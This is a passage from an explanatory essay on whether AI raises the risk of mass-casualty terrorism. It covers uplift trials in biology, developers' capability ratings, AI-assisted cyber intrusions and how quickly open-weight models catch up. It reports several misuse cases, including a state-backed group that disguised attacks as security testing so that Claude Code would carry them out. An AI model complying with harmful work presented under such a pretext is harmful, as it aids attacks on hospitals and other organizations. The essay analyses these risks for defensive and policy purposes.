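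Clauset and Woodard also found that the number of deadly attacks rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed ten or more people stayed roughly constant. Very large attacks may therefore have the same causes as small ones, and the chance of a very large attack depends heavily on how many attacks there are. For 2012 to 2021, they forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4 to 12 per cent chance at 400 a year. No attack that large followed in those years, unless the Islamic State's massacres of Yazidis in August 2014 count as a single event. A decade without such an attack is compatible with either forecast.

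The method assumes that the process behind the attacks stays the same, which the original paper calls unlikely in the long term. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objects to predicting rare events from history alone. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) drops the assumption of a constant process and models daily terrorism deaths from 1968 to 2009 with a Hawkes process, in which one event makes others more likely for a time. This suits the period because September 11 led to the invasion of Iraq, which led to an insurgency that accounts for most of the later rise in deaths.

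A worldwide curve also combines very different conflicts. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) reports power-law exponents from 1.37 to 5.21 for individual conflicts, compared with 2.4 worldwide on the same scale. An attack ten times as deadly is about twice as rare at the low end of that range and about 16,000 times as rare at the high end.

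The curves are useful for attacks that kill thousands, but they are almost no help for the largest disasters, such as engineered pandemics. Extended to a million deaths, the worldwide power law gives a chance of roughly one in 10,000 over forty years, and the two rival curves give much less. No attack in the data involved a weapon that could have killed a million people, so these estimates extrapolate from attacks made mostly with bombs, guns and fire to a very different kind of attack. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size.

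### Too little will, or too little skill?

Mass attacks could be rare because few people want to commit them, or because those who do lack the skill, patience and help. The reason affects how much a new tool would raise the risk. Imagine one world where somebody tries to kill a million people once every fifty years, with an even chance of succeeding, and another where ten people try every year, each with one chance in a thousand. Both worlds would average one success a century, so their death tolls might look identical for decades. If a new tool then gave every attacker an even chance, the average would stay at one success a century in the first world but rise to five a year in the second.

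The two worlds would differ in the number of failed attempts. The second would see 500 in fifty years, far more than the handful of serious efforts documented in the real world. The small number documented favours the view that few people want mass harm, but less strongly than it may seem, because governments may keep some foiled plots secret and people who expect to fail may never begin. According to Zawahiri's memo, al-Qaeda became interested in the weapons when it heard that they were easy to make. A tool that did make them easy to produce might therefore increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

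People who already have the skill provide better evidence. Thousands of biologists could do more damage than Aum did, but investigators have blamed only one for a deadly biological attack, and that person sent letters that warned their readers. This suggests that very few experts are willing to cause mass harm, but willingness may be more common among other people, since long training may deter or exclude some who are dangerous. Aum and the Columbine killers, by contrast, clearly wanted to kill many more people than they did, and both failed for technical reasons.

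Most violent groups have aims they could not achieve if they destroyed the world. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by wrecking global society, and says in the same article that world-destroying weapons would defeat the Islamic State's purpose of ruling the Middle East. Torres elsewhere lists the Islamic State among apocalyptic movements, but its apocalyptic beliefs evidently did not stop it from trying to govern territory. Limited aims offer much less protection against smaller attacks. Al-Qaeda, for example, killed thousands in pursuit of a political programme. Limited aims should discourage attackers from using a contagious weapon that would also kill their own people, but only if they understand how far it would spread.

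The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Most violent people do not want unlimited destruction, and the few who did lacked the skill to cause it. If so, technology that supplied this skill would remove the main obstacle for a small number of people, not create many new attackers, and with a self-spreading pathogen one attacker could be enough. Much would depend on the kind of help it gave. Better instructions would not have fixed Aum's impatience or its habit of chasing fantasies. A tool that could do the work of accomplices would matter more, because an attacker would no longer need people who might refuse to go on or, like the recruits to RISE, go to the police.

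## Does today's AI help individuals cause mass harm?

Aum Shinrikyo had money, time and a wish to kill, but too little skill. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might give people like its members some of the skill they lack. The best models now answer many virology questions better than virologists do, and find unknown security flaws in software. It is harder to establish whether they would enable someone who wants to kill thousands to do it. The evidence is better for biology, where several groups have run experiments with volunteers. Most of the evidence on cyber attacks comes from tests of the models alone and from reports by the companies that make them.

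### Information, laboratory work and attacks

An uplift study compares people who have an AI system with similar people who don't. Such studies measure AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo, typically in randomized trials, according to a paper led by the research organization RAND (abstract reprinted in Signature Science, 2026). In biology the status quo is usually the internet, so the studies measure what AI adds to a search engine. A twofold uplift means that people with AI are twice as likely to succeed. Whether that is a large change depends on their chance of success without AI, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves almost no chance.

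How much AI helps depends largely on what counts as success. A correct answer to a written question shows that someone has the information. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, suitable materials and the ability to notice and recover from mistakes. An attack takes all of this plus money, secrecy and a way to hurt people with the product, and nobody can ethically test a complete attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore warns against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. It also predicts that AI will help different attackers in different ways. People working alone would mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and would still have to do the physical work. An organized group could pool its members' skills to turn the same information into real capability. Insiders at a laboratory can get around verification and monitoring,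 so safeguards in the model would do less to stop them.

In the first studies, people wrote plans. In 2024 RAND compared teams that had a chatbot and the web with teams that had only the web, and found no significant difference (p = 0.64, with 15 teams), according to a table of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's study the same year, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, found small gains that were also not significant.

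The figures rose in 2025. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, in groups of eight to ten, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies that summer and listed no human uplift trial by the other six.

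Models do best on written questions about laboratory problems. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 such questions. Each describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22 per cent on average on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists. The novices therefore got far less from the models than they could have, but across a range of written tests, the 57 novices were still 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it.

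The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Someone would still have to carry out those protocols.

Some specialists are more alarmed by the models' ability to plan than by their knowledge of biology. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says that a chatbot he was testing gave him steps he had not asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. It remains unclear from these statements what a novice could do with the answers.

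### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on that question, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked individually in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

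The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try again as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

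Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked across the workflow.

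Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is about 85 per cent.

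These results are strong evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not reliably guide ordinary novices through such work. The designers had assumed that about 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had expected 27 per cent. An average uplift of more than about 2.6 times per task also looks unlikely. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. With so few successes, it would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

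The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than it often is in practice. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might become much better at using the models.

In the internet group, five people (6.6 per cent) with almost no laboratory experience completed the core tasks without AI. If that baseline had been close to zero, even a large uplift would have meant little. But the 6.6 per cent cannot be used as s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, in the formula for the hazard rate, because it measures only part of the laboratory work, with a harmless virus and everything supplied.

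Even a large uplift in the laboratory might raise the overall risk by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, since there are no outbreaks from which to estimate the relationship, but it makes sense if most of the danger comes from people who are not novices or from steps that the trial left out.

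### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

In an essay published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, one of the trial's researchers notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Participants in the trial had access to o3, but it helped them less than that result would suggest.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Written tests may miss what makes laboratory work difficult, and novices may not know how to get good answers out of a model or recognize bad ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The people who used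 the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

In a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) attribute more of the failure to the models. They used the participants' notebooks and chat records to find out where the DNA assembly went wrong. Before starting the lab work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join, and how. A language model ought to be good at this, since it can be worked out on paper. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested several wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

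That is a success rate of 41 per cent for the manual part of the task, so poor manual skill looks like a smaller obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The number might well have been lower, because people who spotted bad advice were probably better at the rest of the work. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

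No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing rival, Kimi K3, without knowing which. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a workable protocol should have. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. The best evidence about what novices can do with AI therefore comes from models more than a year old, and it probably understates what current models would add.

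### The argument from tacit knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots will produce bioterrorists often point to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), based this argument on the history of weapons programmes. Scientists learned important techniques by working beside people who had mastered them, and documents were a poor substitute. Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses management, because programmes failed when secrecy or bad leadership kept specialists from combining what they knew, as happened at Aum. On this view, chatbots mostly help with what was already the easiest part of the work, finding written information, much of which was public before they existed.

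One reply is that public information can be hard to use. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and getting a complete answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. This explains why AI could help people plan, but it doesn't show whether they could carry out the plan.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera supports the sceptical argument with a calculation. Making a bioweapon takes many steps, and all of them have to work. If there are seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is below 1 per cent. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person would almost certainly fail even if AI made some of the steps easier.

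The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on what AI improves. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.4. If AI raised the chance of success at every step by that much, from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8 to 8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. With three independent tries at each step and no help from AI, the chance of completing all seven would be 39 per cent. Real attackers run out of materials and patience, and they have to recognize a failure before they can correct it, so help with troubleshooting could matter more than help with planning. Gains did not compound in this way in the trial, where few people in either group managed the DNA assembly or the virus production.

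Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a complicated protocol and recognize common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which are widespread. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year 7,500 students, some still at school, compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering organisms.

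The trial partly supports them. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But the simplest route to misuse doesn't necessarily lead to mass harm, and most people with biology degrees have had teachers and colleagues. The tacit knowledge argument seems weakest for repeating a well-documented procedure and strongest for making a weapon that nobody has made before, because the maker then has no record of past failures to learn from and, as Montague argued, can't tell from the design whether a new organism will spread.

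### How developers rate their own models

AI companies similarly distinguish known weapons from new ones when they rate their models. In 2025 they mainly asked whether a model might help people with little training. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or make such weapons. Anthropic therefore released it with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

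As of 2026, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background produce known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions, reports that Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, partly because it gave specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. A model reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

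Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating. It judged, also with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

These ratings are compatible with the laboratory trial, although they look more alarming. The models in the trial were a year or more older than Mythos 5.1. The ratings are also judgements about which safeguards a model needs, so a company may assign a high one because it cannot rule out a danger, even if it has not seen a novice succeed. The companies are also rating their own products, mostly on tests they ran themselves. A CB-1 rating is a reason for precaution, but it is weak evidence about how many people could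 now carry out an attack.

CB-2 probably matters more for deaths on the scale of a pandemic. Most known weapons do not spread from person to person, and vaccines exist for smallpox, which does. If Esvelt is right that nobody yet knows of a virus that would start a new pandemic, a model that helps only with known weapons could make attacks that kill thousands more likely without making bio-doom much more likely. If a scientist published such a virus, help with a known weapon would be enough to start a pandemic.

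AI can also make skilled people more dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, although it still needed human judgement. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on a computer) can increasingly do some biological design work themselves and let experts test many more designs. Giving experts a little help could matter more than giving novices a lot, but very few experts seem to want mass harm, as the anthrax letters suggest.

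People who buy access to a leading model do not get the version that Hong and colleagues tested. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to users it has vetted. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is more restricted and has filters that block dangerous biological requests. Filters reduce the help a malicious customer can get, unless the customer evades them or switches to an open-weight model.

### People who have already used AI to do harm

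There is no public record of a biological attack in which AI played a part, but violent people have used chatbots. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a vehicle packed with fireworks and fuel, which exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. Federal prosecutors said the man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic that May had looked up information about explosives with an AI chat program.

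The two cases show that some people planning violence will ask a chatbot for help, but neither shows much uplift. Both men could probably have found what they wanted with a search engine, and in both attacks the only person who died was the attacker.

AI has helped criminals more in computing than in biology. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into the networks of at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, steal their data and demand money. The model did much of the work that would once have taken a team. The same report described a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, who seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic's account is the main evidence for both cases, and both people wanted money. Still, these cases are closer to real uplift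 than anything on record in biology, because people with limited skill or no team produced working attacks.

State-backed operations are weaker evidence of what individuals can do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded with a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. But the group's members chose the targets, built the system that directed the model, and disguised the attacks as legitimate security testing so that the model would carry them out. A lone attacker with the same model would not necessarily have done as well. The case is relevant to individuals mainly because it suggests that people now need to do less of the work themselves.

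### Cyber attacks and autonomous models

A language model can operate a computer, so it can do much more of the work of a cyber attack itself than of a biological attack, which requires a person to do the lab work. Tests of a model by itself are therefore more informative about cyber attacks than about biological ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, given suitable tools and access but without human direction at every stage. The Michael Dukakis Institute notes that a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out a complete new attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI trained Astra to resist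 attempts to talk it into harmful work, and reports that it is much harder to manipulate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside tests support the claim of a large advance, but also show that "Critical" does not mean a user could break into anything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of simulated scenarios rose from 27 per cent to 59. The security company also set the model goals on real software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra discovered and exploited several unknown flaws, and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard targets. However, most of the medium and hard targets remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

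The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models can link many steps into a complete cyberattack. One simulation takes 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to full control of it. The institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small or badly protected organizations. But even a three-in-ten success rate could be very useful to an attacker with many possible targets, who can move on to another company after failing at one.

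The change could be considerable for lone attackers. Olvera's argument about long chains of steps also applies to computer intrusion, but a model can retry a failed step quickly and at little cost, and one person can run many copies at once. These abilities could raise both N, the number of people able to attack, and s in the hazard rate formula, and let each attacker attack many more targets.

### Could a cyber attack kill thousands?

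No cyber attack has come close to killing on that scale, though some have probably killed people by disrupting hospitals. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Most of the attackers presumably wanted a ransom, and the deaths were a side effect.

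States have caused wider disruption without mass death. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread by itself far beyond its Ukrainian targets. It did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, with no reported mass casualties.

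Malicious software can spread like a pathogen, as NotPetya did, but it can kill people only by disabling machines they depend on. Usually those machines must also stay broken until backup arrangements run out. A few hours without power is mostly an inconvenience, but several weeks without it across a large region in winter could kill thousands. To cause such an outage, an attacker would have to damage many different systems at about the same time and keep their operators from repairing them. This requires detailed knowledge of particular equipment, and until now it has probably also required a team.

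AI could weaken the second of those obstacles sooner than the first. A model that finds flaws in many systems without supervision might let one person attack hundreds of hospitals or power companies at once. The damage might not last, though, and engineers could use similar models to find the flaws first. Killing thousands of people this way therefore seems possible for an individual but still difficult, and Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity seems far out of reach through such attacks alone.

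Cyber attacks could also contribute to mass harm by other means, such as the theft of unpublished research on a dangerous pathogen or the parameters of a leading AI model. Whoever stole a model could use its capabilities in biology without its maker's filters or monitoring. OpenAI now encrypts the stored copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricts employees' access to them.

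## How long do dangerous capabilities stay in few hands?

A capability that one company has can reach everybody else through theft, but it usually spreads without it, because computing gets cheaper, researchers find more efficient methods, rivals have the same ideas, and some companies publish their models. All of this raises N, the number of people able to carry out an attack. Before a capability spreads, defenders can see what is coming and most attackers can't yet use it, so the length of that period matters a great deal.

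### How a capability spreads

The slowest route is for other people to train an equally good model themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this gets cheaper. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of operations needed to reach a given accuracy in recognizing images halved every nine months. Together these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years. The actual cost of training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017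 to $5 in 2021, which is about 200-fold.

This has two consequences. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had already described both for models that need less data. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a higher level, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. By the time a small company can match last year's best model, the leaders have a better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, and to have some time to use their better models to protect people against the weaker ones that follow.

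A small group might be the first to build a dangerous biological tool, with no warning from a large company, because some biological models need relatively little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model of the same year. Leading companies may also overlook what their own models can do until after release. And a better model doesn't always protect against harm done with a worse one. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

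Individuals would have to wait years before they could afford to train a model as good as GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. The two trends above imply that training costs halve roughly every six and a half months, so an equally good model would cost $1 million after about three and a half years and $10,000 after about seven. But if a model's weights (its parameters) are public, individuals only need to run it, which costs far less than training one. The access effect therefore helps individuals mostly indirectly, by increasing the number of companies that can build a capable model, one of which may publish it.

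Methods also spread. Leading developers now say little about how they train their models, so according to Pilz and colleagues, their ideas get out through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent rediscovery. A rival can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Stealing the weights would make all of this unnecessary. A government that stole a model might keep it secret, but publishing a model gives it to everyone on the same day, so N jumps, as it would if a scientist published a pandemic virus.

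### How far behind are open-weight models?

Capabilities that appeared in closed models have reached open-weight models within months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, meaning that chance could explain any lead. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score than the model it is catching up with.

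*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at computer attacks. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

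A later measurement, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cyber index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Another, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), compared general ability on 3 December using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
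| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

These figures don't show a trend. AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had shrunk, but Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's range, and the two used different tests. The general figures differ by about as much as a change of method would produce.

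The real lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, although it adds that the outside companies that host open models for private tests may degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so, as Raschka says, they may have reached a given score before anyone outside could measure it.

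A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI's tests compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest American models. The two institutes' later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, significantly below the latest leaders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. That would make sense, since a closed model that refuses to write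 attacks provides few examples to copy.

Advanced cyber capabilities stayed in few hands only briefly. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, and their finding does not mean that GLM-5.3 builds attacks as well as Mythos Preview does. But Barry's independent estimate of the gap is similar, at six to seven months.

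None of these measurements concerns biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. The measurements therefore don't show how long a company's filters would restrict access to a model's help with pathogens.

The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. Before then, an attacker can cheaply rent hardware to run the larger ones. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which got less far. Running a model at home matters mainly to someone who wants to hide what they are doing from a hosting company.

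### Using the time

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts the danger and doesn't object to these measures for a limited time, but she thinks they can't work indefinitely.

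Toner's reason is that the cost of the best model keeps rising while the cost of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. A government can track who is building the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing centres. To stop people from getting AI help with smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which takes less hardware each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controlling nuclear weapons was feasible only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that it still took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

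So Toner would use the buffer to make the capability less dangerous by the time it is widespread. For cyber attacks, that could mean helping the operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, and planning how to recover. For biology, she suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccines that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, and better detection of outbreaks, though she says she is no expert in either field.

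*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) gives a more general account of the same idea. Most policy tries to change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can avoid harmful use, for instance by deterring it; defend against it, so that an attempt does no damage; or remedy the damage afterwards. At a hospital, for example, criminal penalties might deter an attacker, repaired software might keep the attacker out, and backup records might let doctors keep working if the attacker got in. Societies adapt in a repeating cycle: they identify a risk, work out a response and put it into effect. "Resilience" is the paper's term for the capacity to keep doing this.

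The buffer is only useful if somebody recognizes that it has begun. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that this warning came well before novices could do the work. Defenders need early warning, but it is hard to keep governments spending on protection against a threat that a trial then fails to find.

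### What happens if progress speeds up

According to Epoch AI, open-weight models in early 2026 were on average 8 index points behind the leading models and, by the stricter test, six months behind. This implies that the leaders were gaining roughly 16 points a year. If every 8 points brings one new dangerous capability, a new one would appear every six months and become public six months later. If defenders need five months to prepare for each, they would finish with a month to spare.

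If progress doubles in speed and the lag halves too, each capability becomes public after three months, and defenders are two months late every time. Hiring more people may not help, because the problem is how long each job takes.

If the lag stays at six months instead, defenders still have a month to spare on each job. But a new danger appears every three months, before they have finished with the last one, so they need a second team. Public models also gain 16 points every six months, up from 8, so anyone who falls behind faces a much bigger jump in what attackers can do. This is better than a halved lag, provided that money and skilled people are available.

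| | Original pace | Double pace, lag halves | Double pace, lag fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New danger appears every | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Time before it is public | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Defenders finish | 1 month early | 2 months late | 1 month early, with two teams |
| Gain in public models per 6 months | 8 points | 16 points | 16 points |

Whether faster development shortens the lag depends on what causes it. If followers are slow because research takes time, faster research should shorten the lag. If they are slow because they have to raise money, buy chips and decide whether to publish, it may stay about the same. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, so it does not appear to be shrinking quickly, but the measurements are too rough to rule out a slow decline.

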